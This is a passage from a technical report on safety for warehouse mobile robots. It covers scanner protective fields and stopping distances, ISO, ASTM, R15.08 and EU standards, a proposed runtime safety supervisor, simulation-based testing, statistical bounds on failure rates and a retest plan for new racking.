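An alarm is useful only if the robot then does something safer than carrying on. Engineers call this restricted behaviour a fallback, and it usually means slowing down, stopping or asking a person for help. Maintenance staff can deal with a worn wheel next week, but the robot may have about a second to react to a person in the aisle. For that case, warehouse robots have a separate safety-rated layer that can stop the wheels without input from the navigation software.

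### The safety-rated layer

The safety layer consists of a safety laser scanner, a safety controller and the brakes. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021) explains that the scanner sends out pulses of light, sweeps them round with a rotating mirror, and calculates each distance from the time the light takes to return. By default, an object has to appear inside the protective field on two consecutive rotations before the scanner signals a stop. A larger warning field can make the robot slow down first, so it rarely has to stop. A faster robot needs more room to stop, so the scanner stores many sets of fields, and speed readings from the wheels determine which set it uses.

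Nothing in this chain learns from data, so it detects unfamiliar objects as well as familiar ones, as long as they reflect enough light at the height of the beam. The navigation software can command the wheels to turn, but it can't cancel a stop. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an opinion article, explains that the two are separate because the stop has to work even when the navigation system has misread its surroundings or failed.

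Safety and navigation functions that are otherwise separate sometimes share a sensor. Automation Magazine describes a scanner, the RSL 200, that supplies both the safety function and the distance measurements for navigation. A pallet in shiny wrap could then go undetected by both.

The protective field must be longer than the robot's stopping distance. If the robot travels at speed v, the system takes time t to react, and the brakes slow the robot at a constant rate a, the distance is

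d = v·t + v²/(2a).

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. With a = 1.5 m/s², the results are:

| Speed | Reaction time | Before braking | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 0.10 s | 0.20 m | 1.33 m | 1.53 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.18 s | 0.36 m | 1.33 m | 1.69 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 s | 0.05 m | 0.08 m | 0.13 m |

The shorter reaction time is close to the 95 milliseconds listed for SICK's *MICS3-CBAZ40EN1*, an indoor safety scanner, although the controller and brakes also need time. Slowing down is an effective fallback because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so cutting the speed to a quarter shortens the stopping distance by more than 90%.

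The calculation also assumes particular site conditions. SICK notes that braking distance depends on the load, the surroundings and the state of the wheels. If a wet floor reduces the deceleration a to 1.0 m/s², a robot travelling at 2.0 m/s with a reaction time of 0.10 seconds needs 2.2 metres to stop. A protective field drawn for 1.69 metres would then be half a metre too short, and the scanner could not detect the shortfall.

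### What ISO 3691-4 and ISO 13850 require

The current edition of ISO 3691-4, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), names autonomous mobile robots among the driverless trucks it covers. It applies to the companies that operate the trucks as well as to manufacturers, according to Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023). TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) summarises the previous edition's main requirements:

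- The truck must stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person in its path. The older European standard required only a signal that enabled the brakes to stop it.
- Person detection and brake control must reach performance level d. Performance levels run from a to e, and level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.
- Where the truck has more than half a metre of clearance, it may travel with person detection muted (temporarily switched off), but only at up to 0.3 m/s and in an area with floor markings or extra warnings.

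Protective fields take up space, so muting them can let a robot use narrower corridors. MiR (2024) specifies a corridor width of 1.45 metres for its MiR250 with the default safety settings, and 0.90 metres with a set footprint and muted fields.

ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015) covers the emergency stop, which a person triggers with a single action, usually by pressing a red button. The emergency stop must always be available and must override every other operation. After a stop, a person must reset it deliberately, and the reset itself must not start the machine. Under the standard, the emergency stop supplements safeguards such as the scanner but cannot replace them, since a button helps only if somebody notices the danger in time.

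### Hazards the layer cannot detect

Raising or lowering a flat scanner to detect overhanging loads or forklift tines removes one blind spot but creates another. The manual for SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022) limits the beam to 20 centimetres above the floor so that it detects people lying down.

Stairs and holes are harder to detect because they put nothing in the path of the scanner's beam. Sites mark them as forbidden zones on the robot's map and should also install barriers. A forbidden zone works only while the robot's position estimate is correct, so without a barrier, a localisation error could send the robot towards a staircase even if its scanner is working properly.

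ISO 3691-4 also leaves out people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path, as TÜV Rheinland points out. Another standard, ISO 13855, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s to position safety equipment, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains. A robot at 2.0 m/s takes 1.43 seconds to stop, including 0.10 seconds of reaction time. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.3 metres in that time, so the scanner must detect them 3.8 metres away, compared with 1.53 metres for someone standing still. If the robot travels at 0.5 m/s, 0.8 metres is enough. Lengthening the scanner's field does not help if the person steps out from behind a rack half a metre ahead.

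The scanner also has no information about the load. According to EHS Today, a robot in New Jersey accidentally punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation in 2018. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital.

### Amazon's proposed safety supervisor

At MIT's STAMP workshop in March 2026, Gianpiero Negri, who heads Amazon Robotics' centre for robotics safety, presented a plan to address some of these gaps. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) is a proposal still in development. Its figures are scenario values, not measurements from Amazon's warehouses, and it gives no pilot results.

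Negri uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that can arise even when every component works as designed. Traditional methods go through the parts and ask what happens if each one breaks. STPA looks at commands and feedback instead, in four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as an injured worker, and the hazards that could cause them, such as a robot driving fast near people.
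2. Draw the control structure, showing which person or program sends commands to which part and what information comes back.
3. For each command, look for ways it could be unsafe. It might be missing, given in the wrong situation, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time.
4. Find scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command, often because the controller's internal model of the world is wrong.

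The method identified nine unsafe control actions for an imaginary robot that can only drive normally or make an emergency stop. In one, the motion controller gives no stop command when a person is within braking distance. Negri traces this to several scenarios, including one where staff wear yellow vests that don't match the training data. The perception model's output is confident but wrong, so the controller receives no input that would trigger a stop, even though no component has failed.

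High-visibility clothing is a common safety measure, and Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025) list it for construction sites in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*. They also warn that a measure against one danger can create another, and recommend repeating the risk assessment after every change. The vest scenario shows how a safety measure could create a new danger, but not how often this happens. In the food-factory test described earlier, camera detectors worked well with unusual protective clothing.

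In the lighting scenario, the lamps change from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin, a bluer light, and the model's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. If the decline is even, accuracy drops by only about 0.07 percentage points a day, so nobody is likely to notice it from one work shift to the next.

In the third scenario, a pallet stack has been moved. The robot's position error grows beyond 0.2 metres, nothing triggers a new search for its position, and the robot follows a sensible path from the wrong starting point. In another scenario, a system designed for 20 robots runs 50, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At 2.0 m/s, the extra delay adds 32 centimetres to the stopping distance.

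The proposed remedy is a runtime safety supervisor, placed between the human operator and the robot's navigation controller. It has three parts:

- The *monitor* checks for unfamiliar inputs, drift, delays and failing sensors.
- The *state predictor* runs a virtual model of the robot to estimate risks a short time ahead.
- The *decision engine* chooses a response according to the risk. Negri lists a change of operating mode, a speed reduction and an emergency stop, although elsewhere he refers to four levels.

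After detecting unfamiliar inputs or drift, the supervisor must slow the robot to 0.5 m/s or less within two seconds. The robot must confirm each safety command within 10 milliseconds, and the supervisor repeats an unconfirmed command up to three times. This protects against radio interference, which in one scenario blocks an emergency stop unnoticed.

Graduated responses are clearly better than a choice between full speed and an emergency stop. But the supervisor cannot replace the protective field, because a robot that waits one second and then brakes from 2.0 to 0.5 m/s travels 3.25 metres in the two seconds allowed. The supervisor's drift alarm may also be slow. Negri would start an investigation when a performance indicator worsens by more than 5%. If accuracy were the indicator, reaching that threshold would take about ten weeks in the lighting scenario.

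A more basic problem with these indicators is that a robot can't directly count the people it has failed to detect or measure its own position error. It needs an independent check, such as labelled recordings or floor markers, and Negri does not explain where this would come from. He concludes that the design satisfies all eight of its safety requirements, but so far each one has only a planned solution. A 30-day pilot with 10 robots and a longer trial with 120 had yet to be scheduled.

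### The dispute over learned models

Engineers disagree about whether learned models should play any part in the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. EHS Today argues for keeping them out of safety functions altogether. A safety function has to behave predictably when something goes wrong, and engineers can work through the possible faults of a scanner and a simple controller, but not those of a network with millions of parameters. Test results can't replace this analysis, because they apply only to conditions like those tested. In the Amazon study of lift forks, models with almost identical laboratory scores differed by 90 percentage points in a working warehouse.

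Negri wants the perception system to detect at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 scenarios, which would still allow 1,000 misses. This figure is not directly comparable with performance level d, which concerns the safety system's failures per hour, but few safety engineers would accept a scanner that missed one in fifty people standing in front of it.

The opposing argument is that even a perfectly reliable scanner cannot protect against a hazard it cannot detect. Lidar and ultrasonic sensors often miss small objects close to the robot's base, where a hand or foot may be, according to *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (Shih, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a project by General Motors and the University of Michigan. A camera model could also recognise a person about to step out from a rack and slow the robot before anyone enters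 the protective field. Negri adds that traditional standards assume fully specified behaviour, a countable set of faults and a single round of validation. None of these assumptions fits a robot whose behaviour depends on learned models and a changing building. The models still influence the robot's speed and path even if the safety case leaves them out.

It matters a lot whether the model can only add caution or can also remove it. Shih and colleagues' design illustrates both cases. Their simplest detector projects a laser line on the floor and raises an alarm when an object breaks it. In the laboratory, it missed less than 5% of objects, mostly very thin ones such as rubber bands. Their most advanced detector identifies each object, so the robot can stop for a hand but drive over a small item such as a glove. It achieved a perfect score on the researchers' test images, but if it ever misclassified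 a gloved hand as an empty glove, it would prevent a stop that the simpler detector would have triggered.

On present evidence, the safest arrangement lets learned models slow or stop the robot but never lets them shorten the protective field or override the scanner. However, if a manager raises the speed limit, relying on the camera model to slow the robot near people, workers' safety depends on that model, and it needs the same level of proof as the scanner.

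### Remote assistance, relocalisation and restart

A robot can sometimes restart by itself after its scanner triggers a protective stop. ISO 3691-4 defines automatic restart as resuming without outside input once the conditions that caused the stop have cleared. An alarm from a learned monitor is harder to clear safely, because the monitor's score can fall while the danger remains. One of the unsafe control actions Negri lists is resuming because the robot's perception model's confidence has recovered, although a person is still 0.8 metres away. A sensible restart rule would require an empty protective field and a low score for several seconds.

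Other stops need a person to resolve them. In remote assistance, someone in a control room looks at the robot's camera images and sensor data and chooses what it should do next, while the robot's own software drives it. A person can also steer a robot directly from a distance, but ISO 3691-4 does not apply to remotely controlled trucks.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation provides for a supervisor who receives alerts from an autonomous machine and can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position, according to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*. Many existing fleets will be exempt, because machines lawfully placed on the market before 20 January 2027 stay under the old rules (CE Check, *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*).

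A robot that stopped because it was lost also has to relocalise before it continues. A cautious procedure would be:

1. The robot stays still and searches the map for positions that match its scan.
2. If several positions fit, the remote assistant compares the camera image with the aisle signs and chooses one.
3. The robot drives at walking pace or slower to a floor marker or distinctive corner, and checks the position there.
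4. It returns to normal speed only if the two agree.

Restarting from the old position estimate would repeat the error. The assistant should also report the moved racks or pallets that caused it, or the next robot will stop in the same place. Some robots can try to free themselves first, as Fare does by turning away or backing up. Ogorelysheva and colleagues leave the safe return of a robot caught in a dead zone to future work, since the robot itself may be the source of the problem.

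Remote assistance can save a lot of walking. If each of 100 robots needs help once in an 8-hour shift and each visit takes 5 minutes, the visits take 500 minutes, more than one person's shift. If a remote assistant resolves 80 of the calls in a minute each and colleagues visit the other 20 robots, the total falls to 180 minutes.

However, these calls will not be evenly spaced. When new lamps or moved racks affect the whole site, 30 robots might call within a few minutes, and if there were only one assistant, the last robot would wait almost half an hour. Remote assistance is therefore most likely to be overloaded just after a large distribution shift.

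### The cost of a needless stop

A brief stop delays the robot by more than the time it spends standing still. The MiR250 accelerates at only 0.3 m/s² with a full load. If it brakes from 2.0 m/s at 1.5 m/s² and then returns to full speed, it loses about 4 seconds in addition to the time at rest.

Slowing down does not always save time compared with stopping. If the same robot slows to 0.5 m/s for 5 metres, it loses nearly 10 seconds. At 36 false alarms an hour, the rate calculated earlier for a monitor that is wrong once in 1,000 checks, the robot would lose almost a tenth of its time. Slowing is more worthwhile when it avoids a stop that would need human help, which might take 5 minutes.

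The scanner also causes needless stops. DGUV, the German accident insurance association, warns that a poorly set scanner may occasionally detect parts of its surroundings by accident. Where dust or welding sparks cause false alarms, SICK suggests requiring more than two consecutive detections before a stop, but each extra detection takes another rotation of the scanner and delays the stop. If a rotation takes 40 milliseconds, two more add 16 centimetres to the stopping distance at 2.0 m/s. The protective field must then be longer, so a rack or a passing worker is more likely to end up inside it.

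### When stopping is unsafe

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to end dangerous movement without creating new hazards, and it excludes machines where such a stop would not reduce the risk. Stopping is usually the safest response for a low, stable transport robot. But a robot that stops across a fire exit blocks the escape route, and one that stops just past a blind corner may be hit by a forklift. Negri counts a robot's inability to move as a hazard in itself.

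Hard braking can also tip the load. A free-standing stack starts to tip when the deceleration exceeds g × b / h, where g is 9.81 m/s², b is the horizontal distance from the stack's centre of gravity to its front edge, and h is the height of the centre of gravity above the robot's deck. For evenly filled crates 30 centimetres deep and stacked 1.5 metres high, the limit is 1.96 m/s², which is above the braking rate of 1.5 m/s². If a new customer's crates are stacked 2 metres high, the limit falls to 1.47 m/s², and an ordinary protective stop could tip them onto the person the robot stopped to avoid. The site would have to either secure the load or lower the robot's speed and brake more gently.

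This problem is more serious for two-legged robots. EHS Today notes that a humanoid weighing up to 68 kilograms falls over when it loses power, whereas a wheeled robot stays where it is. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* states that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and on where it is in its stride, so engineers can't use a fixed braking distance.

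For wheeled robots, a site can mark fire exits and blind corners as no-stopping areas, so that a robot with a minor alarm drives out slowly before it halts. Its protective field must stay active while it moves. This works when a robot cannot confidently identify an object, but a robot that has lost its position cannot determine whether it is in a no-stopping area, and a person may have to move it.

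## Testing robots for conditions they have not met

A site can mark its fire exits as no-stopping areas only after somebody has realised that a robot might block them. Engineers test robots partly to find such dangers before they cause an accident. But every test uses conditions that somebody recorded, modelled or set up, and nobody may have considered the condition that later causes trouble. Combining several kinds of test makes sense because each one misses different kinds of shift.

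### From recorded data to the working floor

The cheapest option is to replay recorded sensor data through new software. Engineers with a year of laser scans can run a new localisation program on all of them overnight and compare its position estimates with known positions. The supermarket mapping study used this method. Replay reveals errors caused by gradual and seasonal shifts if the recordings go back far enough. However, the recorded data do not change in response to the new software's decisions. If the old software steered right around a pallet and the new software would steer left, the next recorded image still shows the view from the right. Replay therefore cannot show how a learned policy's steering errors compound. It also cannot test the software on racks, lamps or packaging that arrived after the recording.

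In simulation, the robot's commands change what its sensors measure next, so a small steering error can grow into a collision. Engineers can also safely move racks, double the number of orders or send a simulated person running across an aisle. Simulation suits shifts that are easy to describe, such as a new layout or a busier floor. It is weaker on shifts in appearance and grip because of the reality gap, the difference between simulation and the real world.

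Controlled physical trials use the robot's real sensors and brakes in a test hall. A crew can wrap a pallet in a new customer's film or wet the floor, and see effects that the simulator doesn't model. Each trial takes several minutes, so the crew may manage only a few dozen a day, and someone still has to think of each condition to test.

In site acceptance tests, robots repeat their most important missions in the customer's building before handover. This directly tests whether they can handle a change of site, and is often the first test to do so. A successful test in June is weak evidence that the robots will cope with low winter sun or the December rush.

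A new version can then run in what is often called shadow mode, receiving live data from a working robot while the old version controls it. Engineers examine the moments when the two versions' outputs differ. This tests the new version on real conditions as often as they occur, including some that nobody listed. However, the comparison can miss mistakes that both versions make, and it doesn't show how the new version's commands would affect what happens next. The second limitation is serious for traffic software, because the jams caused by a new route planner appear only once robots follow its routes.

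Any later change to the robot or the building means repeating some of these tests, and results can also depend on when conditions change during a test. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 learned policies for simulated robot arms, with some changes made before a task began and others during it. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the place to put an object had moved beforehand, but in only 29.2% when it moved partway through. Camera changes reduced its success more when they came before the task, with 6.3% success compared with 60.8% when they came during it. Tabletop arms are very different from transport robots, but the result is a good reason to test moving a pallet while the robot is already in the aisle, as well as before it sets off.

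### RVSG and simulated people

Engineers can add a new rack to a simulator in minutes, but realistic human behaviour is harder to invent. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a program called RVSG in *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*. They built it with PAL Robotics to generate simulated people who get in a robot's way.

An engineer gives RVSG a written requirement, such as keeping a safe distance from other objects, and a route for the robot. RVSG also needs an overhead picture of the simulated building. A person labels the areas on it, and a grid gives every free point on the floor a name such as "E15". A vision-language model, GPT-4.1 in this study, describes the layout in words, and a person checks the description. The model then works through five steps:

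1. It writes a scene with human activity that could make the robot break the requirement.
2. It gives each person in the scene a task and a list of areas to visit.
3. It turns each task into a path of grid points.
4. It checks that the paths are possible and match the scene, and corrects any that are not.
5. It writes out the result in a format that the simulator can run.

A separate program, HuNavSim, moves the simulated people along these paths and makes them react to the robot and to each other. After the run, the vision-language model receives everyone's positions over time and a score for how badly the robot broke the requirement. It revises the paths four times, which gives five versions of each scene. RVSG keeps the best version, then prompts the model for a different scene, supplying the earlier scenes and their scores. RVSG stops after ten scenes.

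Wu and colleagues tested PAL Robotics' TIAGo OMNI Base on five routes through a simulated Amazon warehouse with two simulated people. The three requirements were to avoid collisions, move stably and finish in reasonable time. The search used ten scenes for each route and requirement, each in five versions, for a total of 750 simulated drives. The baseline was RVSG without the feedback or the memory of earlier scenes. For collision avoidance, the table shows the robot's average distance to the nearest object and the average number of times it ran into a person.

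| Route | Distance, baseline (m) | Distance, RVSG (m) | Collisions, baseline | Collisions, RVSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 3.72 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.39 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 3.43 | 1.43 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.23 | 1.50 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

RVSG was clearly better than the baseline at producing collisions, although the difference on route 4 was tiny. Its effect on the other requirements was smaller. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose on four of the five routes. The robot took longer to reach its goal on all five, but only by 2% to 7%. Some of RVSG's advantage may come from keeping the best of five attempts, unless the baseline also had five.

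The scores have weaknesses. The distance score is averaged over the whole drive, so a person who walks beside the robot for 20 seconds counts as a worse violation than one who steps in front of it for half a second. The printed formula for jerk lets increases and decreases in acceleration cancel out, so the researchers presumably used the size of each change instead.

The best and worst scenes were then run 30 times each. In the scenes that best brought the robot close to people, the number of collisions had a standard deviation of 5.6 between repeats of the same scene. A single simulator run without collisions is therefore weak evidence that the robot is safe, even in the exact situation tested.

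Wu and colleagues' most important finding for unfamiliar conditions is that guided search covered fewer rare but potentially critical cases, some of which turned up in the unguided version. Feedback is likely to have this effect, because once a worker walking out from a shelf causes a near miss, the next four revisions concentrate on making it worse. RVSG's written scenes were more varied than the baseline's on every route, but the movements of the robot and people were more varied in only 7 of 15 comparisons, and in none of the five for collision avoidance. The researchers suggest combining guided and unguided search.

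### Evolutionary tests at ANYbotics

Evolutionary test generation looks for failures without a language model. It starts from a simple test, makes small changes, keeps the versions that give the robot the most trouble, and changes those again. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues adapted one such program, Surrealist, from drones to ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot made by ANYbotics. The method probably also works for wheeled warehouse robots, since it needs only a simulator, some obstacles, a start and a goal, but a legged robot's failure rates do not carry over to them.

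The researchers wrote five starting tests, each a 10-metre walk past obstacles such as two boxes, two cylinders or the walls of an L-shaped corridor. Surrealist moved, resized and rotated the obstacles, and favoured layouts in which the robot came closest to hitting an obstacle. It first generated 429 tests against an experimental navigation algorithm, A. The researchers ran a newer algorithm, B, on the same tests, and then used Surrealist to generate 422 more against B.

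| Algorithm and tests | Reached the goal | Safety stop | Remainder, mainly timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on tests generated against A | 40.3% | 42.2% | 17.5% |
| B, on tests generated against A | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| B, on tests generated against B | 68.3% | 11.1% | 20.6% |

Algorithm A failed about 256 of its 429 tests. It had particular trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. Sometimes it steered the robot so close to an obstacle that the safety layer stopped it, and sometimes it avoided a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route.

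The comparison is biased towards B, because Surrealist had built the first set of tests around A's weaknesses. A fairer comparison would also run A on the tests generated against B. B's improvement came entirely from fewer safety stops. Its share of timeouts rose slightly, and a timeout in a warehouse still means a late delivery. These percentages don't estimate how often either algorithm would fail in a working warehouse, because the search deliberately chose difficult layouts.

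ANYbotics then used the program for six months on its current navigation software and four candidates for the next release. The results are confidential, so the evidence comes from a survey of eight engineers, three of whom had used the program. All eight rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, and half found its tests more challenging than their usual hand-made ones. All eight also chose regression testing, which checks a new version against old tests, as a valuable use. They were less impressed by its speed. Half said it was about as fast as existing methods and that the main benefit was automation. The respondents were few and worked at a company that helped develop the program, but they have to release working software.

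Field trials of the current release also revealed two new types of failure. To diagnose and fix them, the engineers asked for targeted tests in simulation, which could repeat the failures cheaply in many variations.

### What the simulator leaves out

Half of the ANYbotics engineers reported marginal concern about the gap between simulation and reality, and half reported none. Their doubts were that the simulation lacked sensor noise and moving objects, and that its obstacles were more uniform than those in real industrial sites. Khatiri and colleagues recommend using simulation to search widely for flaws in the navigation algorithm, and keeping physical tests for conditions that might affect perception.

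In the COMPASS trials, however, policies that did almost equally well in simulation performed very differently in the real hall. This is compatible with the ANYmal results, because ANYmal's navigation software works on sensor data that other software has already simplified into shapes and distances, which a simulator can reproduce fairly well. COMPASS steers directly from camera images, so errors in simulated light and texture can affect its commands.

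Engineers therefore have to check the simulator's fidelity for each kind of decision. They can run the same 30 trials in the simulator and in a test hall, and see whether the same conditions cause failures in both. If the robot hits shiny pallets in the hall but never in the simulator, thousands more simulated drives past them will add no useful evidence about that failure. The same simulator might still predict traffic jams well.

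### ASTM's test methods

Results from different test halls are comparable only if engineers measure the same things in the same way. The standards body ASTM International publishes methods for this through its committee F45, and its *First Four Standards Released for Driverless Automatic Guided Industrial Vehicles* describes two of them. F3244 tests how well a vehicle navigates physical and virtual boundaries. F3265 measures an obstacle entering the vehicle's path, the vehicle's position and its loss of speed, which shows how much kinetic energy it has lost. For example, a loaded 500-kilogram robot that slows from 2.0 m/s to 0.5 m/s goes from 1,000 joules of kinetic energy to 62.5 joules.

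A warehouse can use the F3244 navigation method to check a robot in a lane as narrow as its new aisles. It needs a separate test for docking, because F3244 excludes picking up and dropping off loads (ASTM, 2021). The robot may carry a load during the navigation test, but the load has to stay the same throughout.

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Navigation* recommends using F3244 together with F3218, a practice for documenting environmental conditions. The record of those conditions helps buyers judge distribution shift. If a vehicle passed on dry concrete under bright lamps, but the buyer has painted floors and a dimly lit night shift, the buyer can see which differences still need testing.

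The choice of obstacles limits these tests. The committee surveyed manufacturers, users and researchers, and ASTM's *F45* reports that a relatively short list covers the objects vehicles most commonly have to detect and avoid. A common list makes vehicles easier to compare, but it contains familiar objects by design, and a manufacturer can tune a detector to do well on them. A site should therefore add its own awkward loads to the test.

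### How many clean missions are enough

After enough successful missions, it is tempting to conclude that a robot is safe. The calculation is simple. If each mission fails independently with probability p, the probability of n missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n missions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on a robot's failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 missions without a failure. If one mission fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the number of missions needed rises to about 47,000.

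The fleet of 100 robots in the earlier traffic example completes 1,500 missions an hour, so it could reach 30,000 in 20 hours. But the formula counts missions as independent, and these would share the same few days of weather, stock and staff. Some failures depend on the day, for example on whether low sun shines through the dock doors, and for these the number of days matters more than the number of missions. Thirty days without such a failure, if the days are independent, show only that it happens on fewer than about one day in ten.

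A sample of missions can also miss a rare condition by chance. Suppose the robots always fail with a certain shiny wrap, which appears in 1 mission in 20,000. The chance of never meeting it in 30,000 missions is (1 − 1/20,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%. The bound drawn from that clean record would still be correct, because the overall failure rate is only 1 in 20,000. If a new customer's goods then raise the wrap's frequency to 1 mission in 200, a fleet that runs 24,000 missions in a 16-hour day goes from about one failure a day to about 120. The robots are the same, but the bound applied only to the old mix of goods.

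Staged trials are a much quicker way to cover a condition that somebody has identified. About 300 clean trials with the shiny wrap would put the failure rate for that wrap below 1%. If 0.5% of future missions involve it, and 30,000 clean missions cover everything else, the combined bound is

0.995 × 0.0001 + 0.005 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00015,

or 1.5 failures in 10,000 missions. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.) Without the staged trials, the wrap alone could cause failures in up to 50 missions in 10,000.

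The formula also applies only to missions sampled from normal work. Failure-free drives in a simulator bound only the failure rate in that simulator. Tests from RVSG or Surrealist cannot be included in the calculation, because a program selected them for their difficulty, but they are useful for finding conditions that deserve 300 staged trials.

### The site risk assessment in R15.08

R15.08 is the American safety standard for industrial mobile robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists a 2026 reaffirmation of its 2020 text without technical changes. According to A3, the US automation trade association, Part 2 sets requirements for integrating, configuring and customising a robot or fleet for a site.

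Part 2 requires a risk assessment for each installation. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the system integrator (the company that fits the robots to the site) carries out the assessment under one of two general machine-safety standards, ANSI/ISO 12100 or ANSI B11.0. The integrator must reduce the risks to an acceptable level and list the remaining ones in the instructions, including those from expected misuse. EHS Today instead describes the assessment as a duty of the organisations that deploy the robots. In many cases the difference is small, because a warehouse that integrates its own robots or modifies the supplier's system takes on the integrator's duties.

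The assessment can supply test cases. EHS Today suggests asking about potholes, uneven surfaces, overhead obstructions and tight passages, and warns that a checklist for a new building is useless in a 40-year-old one with mixed flooring and scattered columns. If the floor is uneven, for example, testers should check braking and docking on the worst patch. The STPA method described earlier can supply further cases.

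A warehouse that moves its racks changes the robot's surroundings but may not touch the robot system at all. Part 3, which A3 (2026) published on 23 April, deals with this case more directly. It is addressed to users, and ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026) gives management of change as one of its subjects, covering both the robot application and its current operating environment. In practice, these changes should trigger at least a partial retest:

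- New racks, walls, doors, lamps or floor surfaces.
- Loads with a new height, weight or wrapping.
- A higher speed limit, a larger fleet or different traffic rules.
- New software, a retrained model, or a replaced or moved sensor.
- An attachment that changes what the robot does. Adding an arm to a plain transport robot, for instance, puts it in another R15.08 category, Type C.
- A collision, or an unexplained rise in alarms, docking errors or calls for help.

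### Learned safety functions under EU law

In the European Union, some learned safety functions will also need an outside check. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. As adopted in 2023, it requires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, to take part in assessing safety components whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. The requirement also applies to machines with such systems built in, but only to those systems and not to the rest of the robot.

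This category could include a camera model that decides when the robot must stop for a person. It does not include a conventional safety scanner or a learned route planner with no safety function. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers may disagree about whether the term covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze.

The regulation also requires the risk assessment to consider hazards from the foreseeable evolution of such behaviour. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year, which would be useful for replay tests. Retraining may count as a substantial modification if it changes safety in a way the manufacturer did not plan and the new risk requires certain additional protection. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's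 obligations. The regulation sets no minimum number of test missions, so legal approval does not show that a robot has been tested on enough of them.

### A test matrix for new racking

Suppose a warehouse with 100 robots replaces eight rows of racking over a weekend. The new racks are deeper, the aisles are narrower and one of the four cross-aisles closes. The operator also installs a retrained pallet detector. The following plan is illustrative, and its numbers come from the 3/n rule and the earlier examples, not from a standard.

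| Stage | Test | Amount | Pass condition | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run localisation on a slow survey drive through the new aisles, starting one rack bay out | 300 starts | Software corrects or rejects every wrong start | Stock that was not there that day |
| Simulation: traffic | Use last December's orders on the new layout, with one robot stopped for 5 minutes | 30 runs | No deadlock, and at least 95% of the old throughput | Many small delays at once |
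| Simulation: people | Send workers out from the new rack ends, with half the scenes guided by feedback and half unguided | 100 scenes, 10 runs each | No collision caused by the robot | Clothing, glare and dust |
| Test hall: braking | Stop from full speed with the heaviest load, on dry and wet floor | 30 stops per floor | Robot stops within its protective field | Wheels that wear later |
| Test hall: obstacles | Move a standing dummy, a kneeling dummy and a wrapped pallet into the aisle 4 metres ahead | 30 trials each | No contact | Objects nobody chose |
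| Site: docking | Dock with the racks empty, half full and full | 100 docks each | Every dock within tolerance | Unusual stock patterns |
| Site: driving | Drive every new aisle by day and night, checking wireless signal and fire exits | Twice per aisle | No needless stop or lost connection | Winter sun |
| Parallel running | Run the new pallet detector beside the old one | 2 weeks | No missed pallet among the disagreements | Errors both detectors share |
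| Restart | Run 10 robots at 0.5 m/s, then the fleet at normal speed | 3,000 missions per step | No collision or lost position | Failures rarer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Retest | Repeat the docking and driving tests | After a month, in December and after any trigger | As above | Changes nobody reports |

The number of trials limits how low a failure rate each test can establish. Thirty braking trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%, so the braking test supplements the stopping-distance calculation and cannot replace it. The 300 successful docks put the overall failure rate below 1%, but the 100 at each stock level only put the rate for that level below 3%. If a dock fails and engineers change the map or software to fix it, they should restart the count for that test from zero, because the earlier successes came from a different system.

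## How robot delays reach just-in-time production and delivery

Testing misses some robot failures, which then cause late deliveries inside the building during daily work. Most of these delays do no harm outside it. A robot that reaches a workstation five minutes late does not interrupt a worker who still has ten minutes of work, but the same delay can stop an assembly line or leave a parcel on the dock. Such disruptions are more likely under just-in-time supply, in which goods arrive shortly before someone needs them and companies hold little stock to absorb delays.

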